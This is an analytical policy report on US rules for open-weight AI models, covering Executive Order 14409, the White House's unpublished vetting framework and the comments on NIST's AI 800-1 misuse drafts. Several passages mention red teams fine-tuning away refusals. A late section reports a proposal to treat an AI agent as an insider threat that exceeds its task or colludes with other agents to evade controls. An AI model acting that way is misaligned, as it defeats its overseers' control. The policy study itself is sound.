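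President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. For cyber risks, it resembles NTIA's plan more closely than anything the government had done before. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners.

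All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Trump thus adopted a threshold, but crossing it leads to a review rather than the restrictions NTIA had wanted to keep available. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against two of Anthropic's closed models.

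The order goes further on defence, which NTIA had also listed as a possible response. It calls for a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These measures would help against an attacker using any kind of model, and they are among the few responses that still work after a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights.

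Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. They defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to several people briefed on the meetings (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excluded open models and said that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

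The exemption is defensible if, as NTIA reasoned, tests of closed models show what open models will later be able to do. The strongest open models were also Chinese by then, and a voluntary programme could not have reached them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called the framework the wrong tool for models such as Kimi K3, and restrictions on Chinese models a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

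But nobody can recall published weights, so the exemption removes the review where a mistake would be hardest to correct. It also gives an American company an incentive to publish a borderline model, since publishing avoids a month of government testing. The incentive is small because companies can decline the review anyway.

The White House soon appeared to reconsider. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, wrote that officials had told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

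A lot would depend on what "frontier-level" means. If an open model has to match the best closed models of the day, one that always trails by four months will never qualify, however capable it becomes. At AISI's doubling time, when the best closed model can complete 10-hour hacking tasks, an open model four months behind can complete tasks of about 5.5 hours. When the closed model reaches 100 hours, the open one reaches about 55. The open model would fall short of the frontier both times, even though it could now complete tasks ten times as long. A fixed threshold of 20 hours would include it the second time.

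The companies most affected had little chance to comment on the White House's AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that some of these developers feared the framework would favour closed models with the government's approval. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and CDT, asked the White House to publish the framework. NTIA had let anyone comment on its 2024 inquiry. With the same procedure for the framework, a small developer could have pointed out that "state-of-the-art" needed a definition.

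### Where the thresholds stand in December 2026

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early December, it had apparently neither published the framework nor confirmed that the framework covers open models. The NSA may have set a classified threshold for hacking ability, since the June order required one. If so, the threshold covers one kind of risk, and reaching it leads to a voluntary review.

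The federal government has not published a threshold of the kind NTIA proposed, which would specify a risk, an indicator, a number and a set of responses. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is public, but it measures the scale of a model's training rather than a danger. AI companies set thresholds in their own safety policies and decide for themselves whether those thresholds have been crossed.

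CAISI might have been the natural agency to propose thresholds. By late November, NIST had renamed it again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The center's six listed tasks include voluntary testing agreements, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and studies of how widely people use foreign systems. This work could supply most of the evidence for an NTIA-style file, but the tasks don't include setting thresholds or recommending what to do when a model crosses one.

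Some of the measurements already exist. A file on attacks against poorly defended companies could use the simulated 32-step network attack as its indicator. The threshold might be reached when a closed model first completes the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the responses might include warning likely targets and asking American developers to delay comparable open models. By the time Kimi K3 reached that level in 2026, the two most reliable closed models were completing the attack in more than half of their attempts. Officials could have anticipated the capability from the closed models' results, but they had published no threshold for responding to it.

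## What developers owe: NIST's first draft and the objections to it

While NTIA's inquiry considered what the government should do about open models, NIST's guidance covered what developers of powerful models should do, whether or not they publish the weights. NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July, four days before NTIA's report, and took comments until 9 September. Open-source groups and trade associations objected that it would make developers responsible for things they could not control. Some AI safety researchers objected that it let developers decide how much risk was acceptable.

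### The seven objectives

The draft has seven objectives and 21 practices for achieving them. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of documents that would show outsiders what the developer did. Developers may use other practices if they can explain why those work at least as well.

1. Anticipate misuse. The developer lists "threat profiles", each naming a kind of attacker, the capability that attacker would need and the harm they could do. One might describe a small gang that uses a model to find flaws in hospital software. The developer estimates how much the model would help such people compared with the other tools they have, and forecasts its abilities before training it.
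2. Plan how to manage the risk. The developer sets a limit for each threat profile, weighing risks against benefits, and decides what to do if the risk becomes unacceptable before good enough safeguards exist.
3. Prevent theft. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer protects them and, if necessary, halts development until the protection is adequate.
4. Measure the risk. The developer tests for dangerous abilities, often with harmless substitute tasks, and has independent red teams attack the safeguards. The tests should cover what an attacker could do with the weights and additional software.
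5. Release the model only when the risk is under control. The developer gathers evidence that its safeguards work, and changes, delays or cancels the release if the risk exceeds its limit. It should consider leaving a margin for tricks that people discover later.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it. The developer monitors use where possible, protects employees who report problems, promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and pays rewards for finding flaws.
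7. Be transparent. The developer publishes regular reports on risks, safeguards and training data, gives independent people enough detail to hold it to account, and reports misuse to incident databases.

A developer that publishes its weights can follow much of this, but not all of it:

| Practices | Can an open-weight developer carry them out? |
|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3: list threats, estimate their impact, forecast capabilities | Yes |
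| 2.1 and 2.2: set limits and plan ahead | Yes |
| 3.1 to 3.3: prevent theft of the weights | Only before release |
| 4.1 and 4.2: test capabilities and safeguards | Yes, but only tests before release can stop it |
| 5.1 to 5.3: assess the release, add safeguards, decide | Only before release |
| 6.1: monitor use | On its own service, but not on other people's computers |
| 6.2: respond to misuse | It can change later models, but cannot recall or repair copies |
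| 6.3 to 6.5: protect staff who report problems, protect researchers, pay rewards | Yes |
| 7.1 and 7.2: publish reports and account for decisions | Yes |
| 7.3: report incidents | Only those it hears about |

By this count, an open-weight developer can carry out twelve practices much as a closed developer would, six only before release, and three only in part, because it cannot monitor or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. A closed developer uses monitoring and withdrawal to correct mistakes, so an open-weight developer depends much more on getting Objectives 1 to 5 right.

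The draft also uses the size cutoff from Executive Order 14110. It lists sexual abuse imagery among the misuses developers should consider, but mentions the smaller image generators that produce most of this imagery only in a footnote, as models outside its scope.

### Whether the draft discouraged open release

Ball (2024), then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, wrote in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1* that the draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Of the 14 example safeguards in the draft's appendix, Ball counted nine that were fully incompatible with open release and another that seemed to advise against it altogether. The remaining four applied only to training, so any developer could use them.

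That count assumes that the developer has already decided to publish. A developer that is still deciding can follow at least three of the nine safeguards by letting a small group try the model first, restricting a risky model to its own staff, and limiting which employees can access the weights. The safeguard that seemed to advise against open release is only to consider when publishing is appropriate. But Ball was right that several others, such as blocking dangerous requests, do not work on downloaded copies. Ball wanted guidance on methods that stop users from undoing safeguards by fine-tuning. These are among the few protections that could remain effective after release, but the draft covers them in only one line.

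Ball also thought the objective on theft implied that publishing weights was a failure. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, had a similar worry and asked NIST to say that confidentiality matters only for proprietary models. The objective is narrower than these critics feared, because it covers theft only where preventing it is necessary to manage misuse. But even a developer that intends to publish should guard the weights until testing ends, since it does not yet know whether the model is safe to release.

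The sharpest criticism came from TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. In a comment with the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Jung (2024) called the positions of NIST and NTIA "irreconcilable". Jung argued that NTIA had weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open models, while NIST told developers to reduce risk and ignored the benefits. Jung described the three practices under Objective 5 as "flatly hostile" to open models.

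Two of Jung's claims about the draft are wrong. Jung wrote that it mentions weighing benefits only in a footnote at the end, but Practice 2.1 tells developers to weigh benefits against risks when they set their limits, and those limits govern the release decision. Jung also wrote that the practices apply equally to open and closed developers, but Objective 6 makes exceptions for models whose weights are widely available. It suggests that their developers find other ways to look for patterns of misuse and use what they learn to decide about future models. These exceptions are thin, since the draft doesn't say what the other ways might be.

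The contrast with NTIA is also weaker than Jung made it. NTIA advised the President on whether the government should restrict open models, whereas NIST advised companies on what to check before releasing one. A government can sensibly decline to ban a product and still urge its makers to test it. The draft includes part of the marginal risk test, because Practice 1.2 compares the model with other tools available to an attacker. But Objective 5 doesn't repeat the comparison, so a developer could follow the draft and withhold a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

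The AI Alliance wanted NIST to adopt NTIA's standard explicitly, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a point-by-point comparison of the two documents. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) supported the draft overall and proposed a smaller change. It asked NIST to state that practices such as monitoring an online interface should not dissuade anyone from open release without evidence of marginal risk. This statement would have answered much of the criticism, but it would also have put the burden of proof on those who want the weights withheld.

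Jung preferred two documents, one for open models and one for closed ones, or at least a revised draft that marked which practices applied to which. Omaar's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* summarises a similar request from the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had also written to NTIA, for guidelines tailored to both kinds of model. Marking the practices would be useful, but two documents would be awkward, because a developer most needs advice when deciding whether to publish its weights, and until it has decided, it doesn't know which document to follow.

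### Who answers for what other people do

The draft focuses on a model's "initial developers", the organisations that train it, because, according to NIST, they have the most influence over what the model can do, who can access it and what safeguards it has. The draft mentions others, including companies that build on the model and outside auditors, but recommends no practices specifically for them.

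The AI Alliance said the draft would force developers to "micromanage" what others do with their models. It said a typical business building an application defines the task, chooses a model, collects data, adapts the model, adds safeguards, assesses the risk and monitors the result, and that the original developer sees none of this. A business might use a model's ability to summarise text to list a restaurant's lunch options or to describe threats from a terrorist organisation, and only the business knows which. The Alliance wanted NIST either to write guidance for everyone involved or to ask less of the initial developer.

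SIIA (2024) agreed that duties should be spread along the supply chain. It said that measuring misuse depends heavily on who uses the model and how, and that those who deploy and use open-source models share responsibility for the risks.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) thought any liability should fall on what the economics of law calls the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer could filter dangerous material out of its training data for $1 million, and each business using the model could get the same protection for $10,000. If 20 businesses use the model, they would spend $200,000 in total, so the duty should be theirs. If 500 use it, they would spend $5 million, so the duty should be the developer's. The principle therefore often favours giving duties to the developer of a popular model, contrary to what ICLE seems to have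 expected. ICLE also wrote as if the draft created a system of liability, which it did not.

A more serious problem with these arguments is that the draft covers only deliberate misuse, while the AI Alliance also counted mistakes by inexperienced businesses. CISA had distinguished such accidental harms from misuse in its response to NTIA. Sharing duties works well for accidental harms, but it helps with deliberate misuse only when a criminal reaches the model through an honest intermediary, such as a cloud company or app maker. Otherwise, only the initial developer can prevent the harm, and only before release.

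The draft calls for less supervision than the word "micromanage" suggests. It recommends monitoring only "where possible". Under the draft, developers should ask the companies that distribute their models to watch for misuse and share what they find, and should advise businesses on what precautions to take, which still leaves the businesses to run their own affairs.

CDT and Data & Society (2024), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, made the more useful criticism that a developer's tests and safeguards may no longer be reliable once somebody adapts the model. For example, testers might measure how often a chatbot agrees with its users to flatter them, as a sign that it could manipulate people. That result would be of little use in judging the same model in an app that sets reminders. Businesses may also remove safeguards by accident when they adapt a model.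 The two groups wanted developers to document these limits so that businesses know what they still have to test. An open-weight developer can do this as easily as a closed one.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, wanted the initial developer to do more. Their comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gives their own views and not GovAI's. They suggested that developers set up channels for exchanging reports of misuse and consider restricting how others may adapt a model. Their reason was that adaptation can make a model more capable as well as remove its safeguards. A closed developer can enforce restrictions through its online service, but a company that publishes weights can only write them into a licence, which criminals are unlikely to obey.

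### Practices that nobody yet knew how to carry out

NIST opened the draft by listing seven unsolved problems. For example, success on one task may not predict success on a similar-looking one, and testers can't easily imitate a patient attacker. Methods for judging whether safeguards work were also new. The AI Alliance complained that NIST then recommended practices as if these problems were solved, and asked the agency to promote research instead of expecting developers to use "protocols that do not yet exist".

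SIIA suggested labelling a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance existed. It wanted the label because lawmakers had begun writing NIST's guidance into statutes (SIIA cited Colorado's AI law), so a regulator might one day demand a practice that nobody can carry out. SIIA thought Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one, because people would expect "managing" risk to mean eliminating it. The draft calls only for keeping risk within the developer's own limits, but SIIA's fear was plausible because a court could adopt a guideline without its caveats.

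The complaint is fair for measuring risk, but not for listing likely attackers, protecting employees who report problems or paying people for finding flaws, none of which needs new science. Stanford HAI cited a study in which changing only the format of the questions moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also reported that only three of 14 major developers ran tests for deliberate misuse that outsiders could reproduce. Stanford HAI asked NIST to list what developers should publish, such as the exact prompts and the code for scoring answers, so that others could find the mistakes, but it did not conclude that developers should wait for better methods.

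MIRI (2024) largely agreed with industry about the state of the science. It found the draft's language overly optimistic and doubted that anyone could carry out many of the recommendations effectively. But while SIIA wanted NIST to limit its advice to what was technically feasible, MIRI thought a developer that could not measure a powerful model's abilities should perhaps not release it widely. MIRI worried that passing a weak test would create false confidence, because such a test can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find.

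MIRI has the better argument where a mistake would be severe and permanent. An unreliable test gives little assurance that a model is safe, and a developer can't withdraw open weights when a better test comes along. But there is always some uncertainty about what a model can do, so the same reasoning would also count against releasing ordinary models. MIRI's argument therefore needs a way to decide which models are powerful enough to deserve such caution.

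### Accidents, misaligned systems and biology

MIRI accepted that the draft covered only misuse, but wanted further guidance on accidents and on misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It pointed out that these dangers overlap with misuse. A criminal who runs a powerful model carelessly could cause an accident worse than the crime, or use the model to speed up unsafe AI development.

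The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) also asked NIST to cover accidental misuse, or to say in the title that the guidance did not. Its main request was to include biological models by name. Its example was ESM3, a family of protein-design models with up to 98 billion parameters. The developers published the weights of a smaller version, based on a model with 1.8 billion. Before training that version, they removed sequences unique to viruses, sequences from a government list of dangerous agents and toxins, and 9,462 keywords related to viruses and toxins, about 14 per cent of the total.

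An open-weight developer can take this kind of precaution under the draft, and the center praised it. But the center also noted that somebody could add viral data back by fine-tuning, though it knew of nobody who had. The published version was far too small to meet the draft's definition, so naming biological models would not have brought it under the guidance unless NIST also changed the size requirement.

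The draft did not address a problem with testing biological models. A red team that gets a chatbot to explain a known weapon mostly recovers information experts already have, but one that gets a biological model to design a more dangerous virus has created a new hazard. Confirming that the design works would mean making the virus. The center recommended testing whether the model can design something harmless of similar difficulty, and keeping the details secure.

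### Who sets the limits, and when a developer should stop

Under the draft, each organisation decides how much risk it will accept and should keep revising its limits, including when it expects greater benefits from the model. A company can therefore follow every recommendation and still release a dangerous model if it has set a high limit.

MIRI wanted people outside the company to have a say in this decision. It said independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise the limits, and ideally qualified outsiders would set or approve them. MIRI also wanted the limits to be numerical, such as a promise not to release a model if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that doing so leads to more than 1,000 deaths.

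A limit like this is clear, but checking it is hard. Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could seriously help with making a weapon. The developer has a test that never raises a false alarm but misses 30 per cent of the models that have this ability. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2 per cent.

If there is then a 1 in 20 chance that somebody uses the ability to kill more than 1,000 people, the overall risk is about 1.6 in 1,000, and the company may not release the model even though it passed the test. If the test misses only 10 per cent, the risk falls to about 0.55 in 1,000 and the company may release it. The decision depends on the test's error rate, which developers usually don't know, and on two other numbers that are mostly guesses.

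MIRI recognised the problem and suggested a different procedure for the most severe risks. The developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Independent experts would then assess it. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, because a lack of evidence would count against release.

Schuett and colleagues also thought risk estimates were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They wanted developers to rely on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and what protections are in place. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon needs certain safeguards before release. The developer can test for that ability more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Under their proposal, the acceptable level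 of risk would help determine the threshold. They would ask for safety cases only for the most capable models, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would let developers of weaker models follow a lighter version of the guidance.

They also proposed special treatment for open models, including a more thorough risk assessment before the release of a highly capable one. They said developers should consider alternatives to publishing, and should not publish a model more capable than all existing ones. The last rule is easy to understand and would stop a developer from giving everybody a new level of ability at once, but it would stop little else. A model slightly weaker than the best closed one would pass, even if the closed model were safe only because of safeguards that the open model lacks. So would a model that is mediocre in general but better than any other at designing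 viruses. Most open models of 2026 would have passed, because they generally trailed the best closed ones by several months.

In the draft, NIST told developers to halt development if they could not protect a dangerous model from theft, and said in an appendix that the right choice may sometimes be not to develop a model at all. MIRI objected that these were considerations and not commitments. It asked developers to name "red lines" in advance, tied to specific tests, and to promise firmly to halt development or limit deployment if a model crossed one.

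MIRI said developers of powerful models may need to choose a form of release they can reverse, such as an online interface, instead of publishing the weights. It also wanted every developer to have a procedure for quickly shutting down public access to a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

### A dangerous capability found before release

A hypothetical company plans to publish the weights of its 70-billion-parameter model on Monday. The Wednesday before, its red team fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and finds that it can guide a person with basic computer skills through breaking into a small company's network.

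Under NIST's draft, the company would compare the model with other tools that such a person could use, and estimate how many more people could carry out the attack. It could not count the refusals as protection, since the red team has shown how to remove them. If the company has decided to accept at most a doubling in the number of capable attackers, but the red team's results point to a fivefold increase, it should change, delay or cancel the release. It might try to remove the ability, or offer the model through an online service where it can watch for attacks. But the company chose the limit, and can raise it without asking anyone if it expects greater benefits from the model.

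The AI Alliance also wanted developers to attack their own models and fine-tune them for safety before release. Developers would then compare the remaining danger with that of existing tools and weigh it against the benefits of openness. They would publish the model with a guide and safety software for businesses, collect reports of harmful outputs, and fix problems in later versions. None of this would stop someone from repeating the developers' attacks. The Alliance's submission does not include a level of danger at which a developer should withhold the weights.

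MIRI wanted the company to write down its red line before the tests, such as a promise not to publish a model that can guide a novice through a network attack. The company would then have to keep that promise even if it had already announced a release for Monday. Unclear results would be a reason to keep the weights private and offer the model through a service that the company can shut down.

The answers also depend on what other people have already published:

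| | A similar open model is already available | No comparable tool exists |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft | Probably publish, since attackers gain little | Publish only if the risk is within the company's own limit |
| AI Alliance | Publish with safety tools | The marginal risk is high, but no stated point at which to withhold |
| MIRI | Keep to an online service if the company's red line or the uncertainty requires it | The same |

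MIRI's approach helps least when a similar model is already available, because attackers can download that one instead. The AI Alliance's approach is weakest when no comparable model exists, because the steps it recommends all lead to publication, even though the Alliance's own marginal risk standard implies that the company should hesitate. NIST's draft can handle both situations, but only if the company sets a sensible limit and keeps to it under commercial pressure. MIRI proposed fixing the limits in advance and having outsiders review them. Both measures would make that more likely, and NIST could have added them without giving up the comparison with existing tools. The AI Alliance later reported that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations in the second draft.

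## The second NIST draft and what became of it

NIST released the second draft of its misuse guidelines on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. In this draft, NIST accepted several requests from industry and open-source groups but also dropped some of the firmest advice in the first draft. NIST appears never to have finished the guidelines, and its later publications deal mostly with how to test models.

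### How NIST answered the first round

The second draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute keeps the first draft's seven objectives but has 20 practices instead of 21. Three new appendices cover methods of testing, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. They fill 33 pages, more than the entire first draft.

Some first-round requests concerned the structure and scope of the guidelines. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended putting the objectives in the order of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for future guidance on accidents and misaligned systems. NIST dealt with these and the other main requests as follows:

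| Request in 2024 | Result | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the marginal risk standard (AI Alliance) | Granted | Applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" |
| Stop implying that publication is a failure of security (Ball) | Granted in part | "Unauthorized access (if necessary)" replaces "model theft" |
| Tailor the advice to open and closed models (Jung, Center for Data Innovation) | Granted in part | "Accounting for differences in deployment strategies" |
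| State that monitoring practices should not deter open release without evidence of marginal risk (Stanford HAI) | Left | No such statement |
| Advise other companies too (AI Alliance, SIIA) | Granted in part | A section on eight kinds of actor |
| Label untested practices "aspirational" (SIIA) | Granted in part | Objectives may be "difficult to fully achieve" |
| Follow the product's life (IAPS) | Granted in part | Same order, with a diagram of the stages |
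| Tie safeguards to capability thresholds (Schuett and colleagues) | Granted in part | "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations", without thresholds |
| Set numerical limits and let outsiders review them (MIRI) | Left | Developers consider their own "risk tolerances" |
| Cover accidents and misaligned systems (MIRI) | Left | "Does not cover risks from accidental AI harms" |
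| Cover specialised biological models (Johns Hopkins center) | Left | "Out of scope for this appendix" |

NIST did not explain which comments led to which changes. But it mostly accepted requests to narrow or soften the guidelines, and set aside requests to extend them to other dangers or give outsiders more power.

SIIA had wanted NIST to label individual practices so that a regulator could tell which ones nobody yet knew how to carry out. In response, NIST changed its definition of every objective from "an aspirational outcome" in the first draft to "a target outcome" in the second, and conceded in a footnote that the science might not yet allow developers to achieve some objectives fully. It still did not label individual practices.

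### Marginal risk, with an example from hacking

In the first draft, only one of NIST's practices called for developers to compare a model with other available tools. In the second, NIST limited the whole document to marginal risk, citing NTIA's report and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. A developer can now argue that a model needs no further safeguards under the guidelines if it adds no risk beyond that of existing tools. The change removes most of the conflict that Jung saw between NIST and NTIA.

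The cyber appendix gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20 per cent of an attacker's time. A 10-hour attack would then take 8 hours, so the attacker could carry out five attacks in the time four used to take. If the harm rises in proportion, it becomes 1.25 times the baseline, and the model's marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

NIST warned that real effects are rarely so regular. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, which would shrink the increase, but cheaper attacks may also draw more attackers.

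It also named two other ways in which a model can add to the harm. A larger share of attacks may succeed, and more people may become able to attempt them. These effects multiply. If attackers make 25 per cent more attempts each, 20 per cent more of the attempts succeed, and there are 50 per cent more attackers, the harm becomes

1.25 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the baseline.

A developer that looked at each effect separately might call all of them modest, even though together they more than double the harm.

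NIST suggested taking the baseline from the current costs of cyberattacks and counting existing models among the tools attackers already have. The baseline therefore rises as models improve, which is the problem critics see with marginal risk generally. NIST did not recommend also keeping a fixed baseline.

### What changed for open-weight developers

NIST listed open models among the second draft's five main updates, and said it had made the guidelines easier for developers of open models to apply in proportion to the risk. It did this largely by removing language those developers had objected to. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to widen access, for instance by publishing weights, "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". In the second, it advised them to make the decision "based on available safeguards and their efficacy". If the risk is too high,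 the second draft recommends that they consider modifying or delaying the release, but it no longer includes the first draft's option of cancelling it.

NIST also removed the word "weights" from the objectives on release and monitoring, where the first draft had warned that publishing weights can severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The warning that a developer will have few ways to stop further sharing or modification now appears only in Appendix B. The main text is therefore less hostile to open release but also less helpful to somebody deciding whether to publish.

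Appendix B has two useful additions. NIST suggests that developers first offer a model through an online interface, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. It also says that after publication they should keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions made for harmful purposes. A platform could, for example, remove a copy altered to no longer refuse harmful requests, though people who had already downloaded it would keep it.

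Trying a model online first has the same weakness as Barrett's proposal for staged release, because the trial shows only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. Ball had wanted more guidance on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. NIST left its single line on such safeguards unchanged, but added a suggestion to try "unlearning", or removing harmful knowledge from a model after training.

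The second draft also no longer asks developers to set limits on risk in advance. If a company discovered a few days before a release that people could remove its model's refusals and use the model to break into small networks, it would instead recognise that its planned safeguard had failed and take the steps it had prepared for that. This is sensible but incomplete, because when a release date is close, a developer is less likely to forget a limit it has already written down.

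### Other companies in the supply chain

In July 2024, NIST wrote that other companies and organisations were "not the focus", but the second draft has two pages on what they can do. Cloud companies can protect the weights they store, and app stores and model-hosting platforms can adopt terms of service against misuse and watch for violations. Businesses that adapt a model should start with the original developer's information about its risks and then consider their own safeguards. NIST also describes roles for auditors, researchers, government agencies and the public.

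This partly addresses the AI Alliance's complaint that the original developer cannot supervise everyone else. But the draft gives most of the groups only a paragraph and a reference to objectives that NIST wrote for developers. NIST says that developers "may share responsibility" with others in many cases, but does not explain how to divide it. If a business accidentally removes a safeguard and a criminal takes advantage, the business and the developer could still reasonably blame each other.

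### The new advice on testing

Appendix C sorts tests by how they work and what they can prove. A test can be a set of written questions, a simulated computer network or an experiment in a real laboratory. Some tests show only that one model is better than another, while others resemble real misuse closely enough to indicate how much harm the model could do.

Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. If a model cannot find security flaws in a few lines of code, it probably cannot find them in a large program, but success on the short test does not show whether it can. For sexual abuse imagery, NIST suggests checking whether a model can make explicit videos of adults, as partial evidence that it could make them of children. Thorn suggests a similar indirect test. But the guidelines still do not cover the small image generators used for most of this harm.

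The chemical and biological appendix divides what models can do into seven kinds of task and sorts them by how much legitimate use they have. Reviewing scientific literature has many benefits and some potential for misuse. Guiding a user through laboratory work is also useful, but potentially much more dangerous. Helping to spread a harmful agent or evade DNA order screening has almost no legitimate use. NIST suggests identity checks for the least dangerous tasks, proof of institutional affiliation for the intermediate group, and very restricted access for the last.

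None of these access rules works on a downloaded model. Of the four safeguards NIST discusses at length in this appendix, open-weight developers can rely on two after release: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and working with suppliers such as DNA synthesis companies. NIST warns that someone who steals the weights could undo the filtering by fine-tuning the model on the missing data, but it does not mention that anyone who downloads published weights could do the same.

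NIST says that uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who do not, generally need enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. By that standard, both RAND's study and the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were probably too small. NIST also recommends paying special attention to the best performers, since a small average benefit could hide a large one for a few people.

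Few developers can afford such studies, so NIST offers a cheaper method. Suppose a laboratory study has found that model A helps people make viruses. If model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems, B's developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. This comparison of abilities is reasonable, but it can mislead an open-weight developer. If A is available only through a monitored service and B's weights are public, B could be more dangerous despite its lower score.

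In the cyber appendix, NIST acknowledges that users will improve a model in ways that no test before release can reproduce, and tells developers to allow for this. It also suggests giving defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. This head start may be less useful than it sounds, because organisations are often slow to install patches and some old systems no longer receive any.

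### The comments of March 2025

CDT called the second draft "a marked improvement" and particularly welcomed the advice for other actors. It also praised NIST for better guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. This praise is fair for the chemical and biological appendix, which sets out both for each kind of task. But in the main text, NIST had removed its instruction to weigh the model's benefits when setting limits, and instead told developers to consider the costs and benefits of the safeguards.

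CDT still wanted developers to consult independent experts when they list threats and design tests, include such experts in their red teams, and let independent evaluators examine a model before release. It wanted these experts to include social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave or how abuse imagery spreads.

A comparison of the drafts strengthens CDT's case. In the 2024 draft, NIST told developers to rely on red teams of outside experts who were "meaningfully independent". In the 2025 draft, it made independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. NIST also dropped a recommendation that developers share information about their risk management with independent people who could publicly disclose its failings. The second draft reduced the influence of outsiders, which MIRI had wanted NIST to increase.

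CDT also asked NIST to explain the purpose of each document it recommends, because a file for internal use needs a different form from a public report. It wanted monitoring that protects privacy, and gave the example of Clio, a system the AI company Anthropic uses to study anonymised, aggregated data on how people use its models. In both drafts, NIST had suggested the simpler measure of scanning for misuse with automated tools and then having people check the results.

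In *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on technology and national security, objected to the draft's new diagram of a model's life cycle. NIST had included the diagram to try to meet IAPS's request, and had based it on a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The scheme's stages overlap and need not follow one another, so the institute thought it would be hard to match each safeguard to the right stage. It proposed seven stages, from collecting data to maintaining the finished system.

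The institute also proposed a practice in which developers would study both the misuse they had detected and the misuse they had missed, and use the findings to improve their methods. NIST already recommended checking periodically whether detection works, but the institute wanted developers to examine failed responses as well and share what they learned. An open-weight developer could do this only for incidents it heard about.

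Its most unusual suggestion was to treat the AI model itself as a possible insider threat. An AI agent with legitimate access to a company's systems might go beyond its task or work with other agents to get around controls. This threat does not fit easily into guidelines on misuse, which NIST defined as deliberate harm by people. The suggestion resembles MIRI's request for guidance on misaligned systems, which NIST had left aside.

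Neither letter contained complaints about the treatment of open models. CDT's silence on this point is mildly encouraging for NIST, because CDT had defended open release in NTIA's inquiry. The Institute for Security and Technology cited its own June 2024 report on openness and malicious use in its letter, but made no request specific to open weights. The AI Alliance, which had been among the strongest critics, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. These responses do not show that open-weight developers in general were content.

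### Guidelines without a final version

NIST last updated its announcement of the second draft on 4 February 2025, while the comment period was still open. It does not seem to have published a final version since, or announced that it was withdrawing the guidelines.

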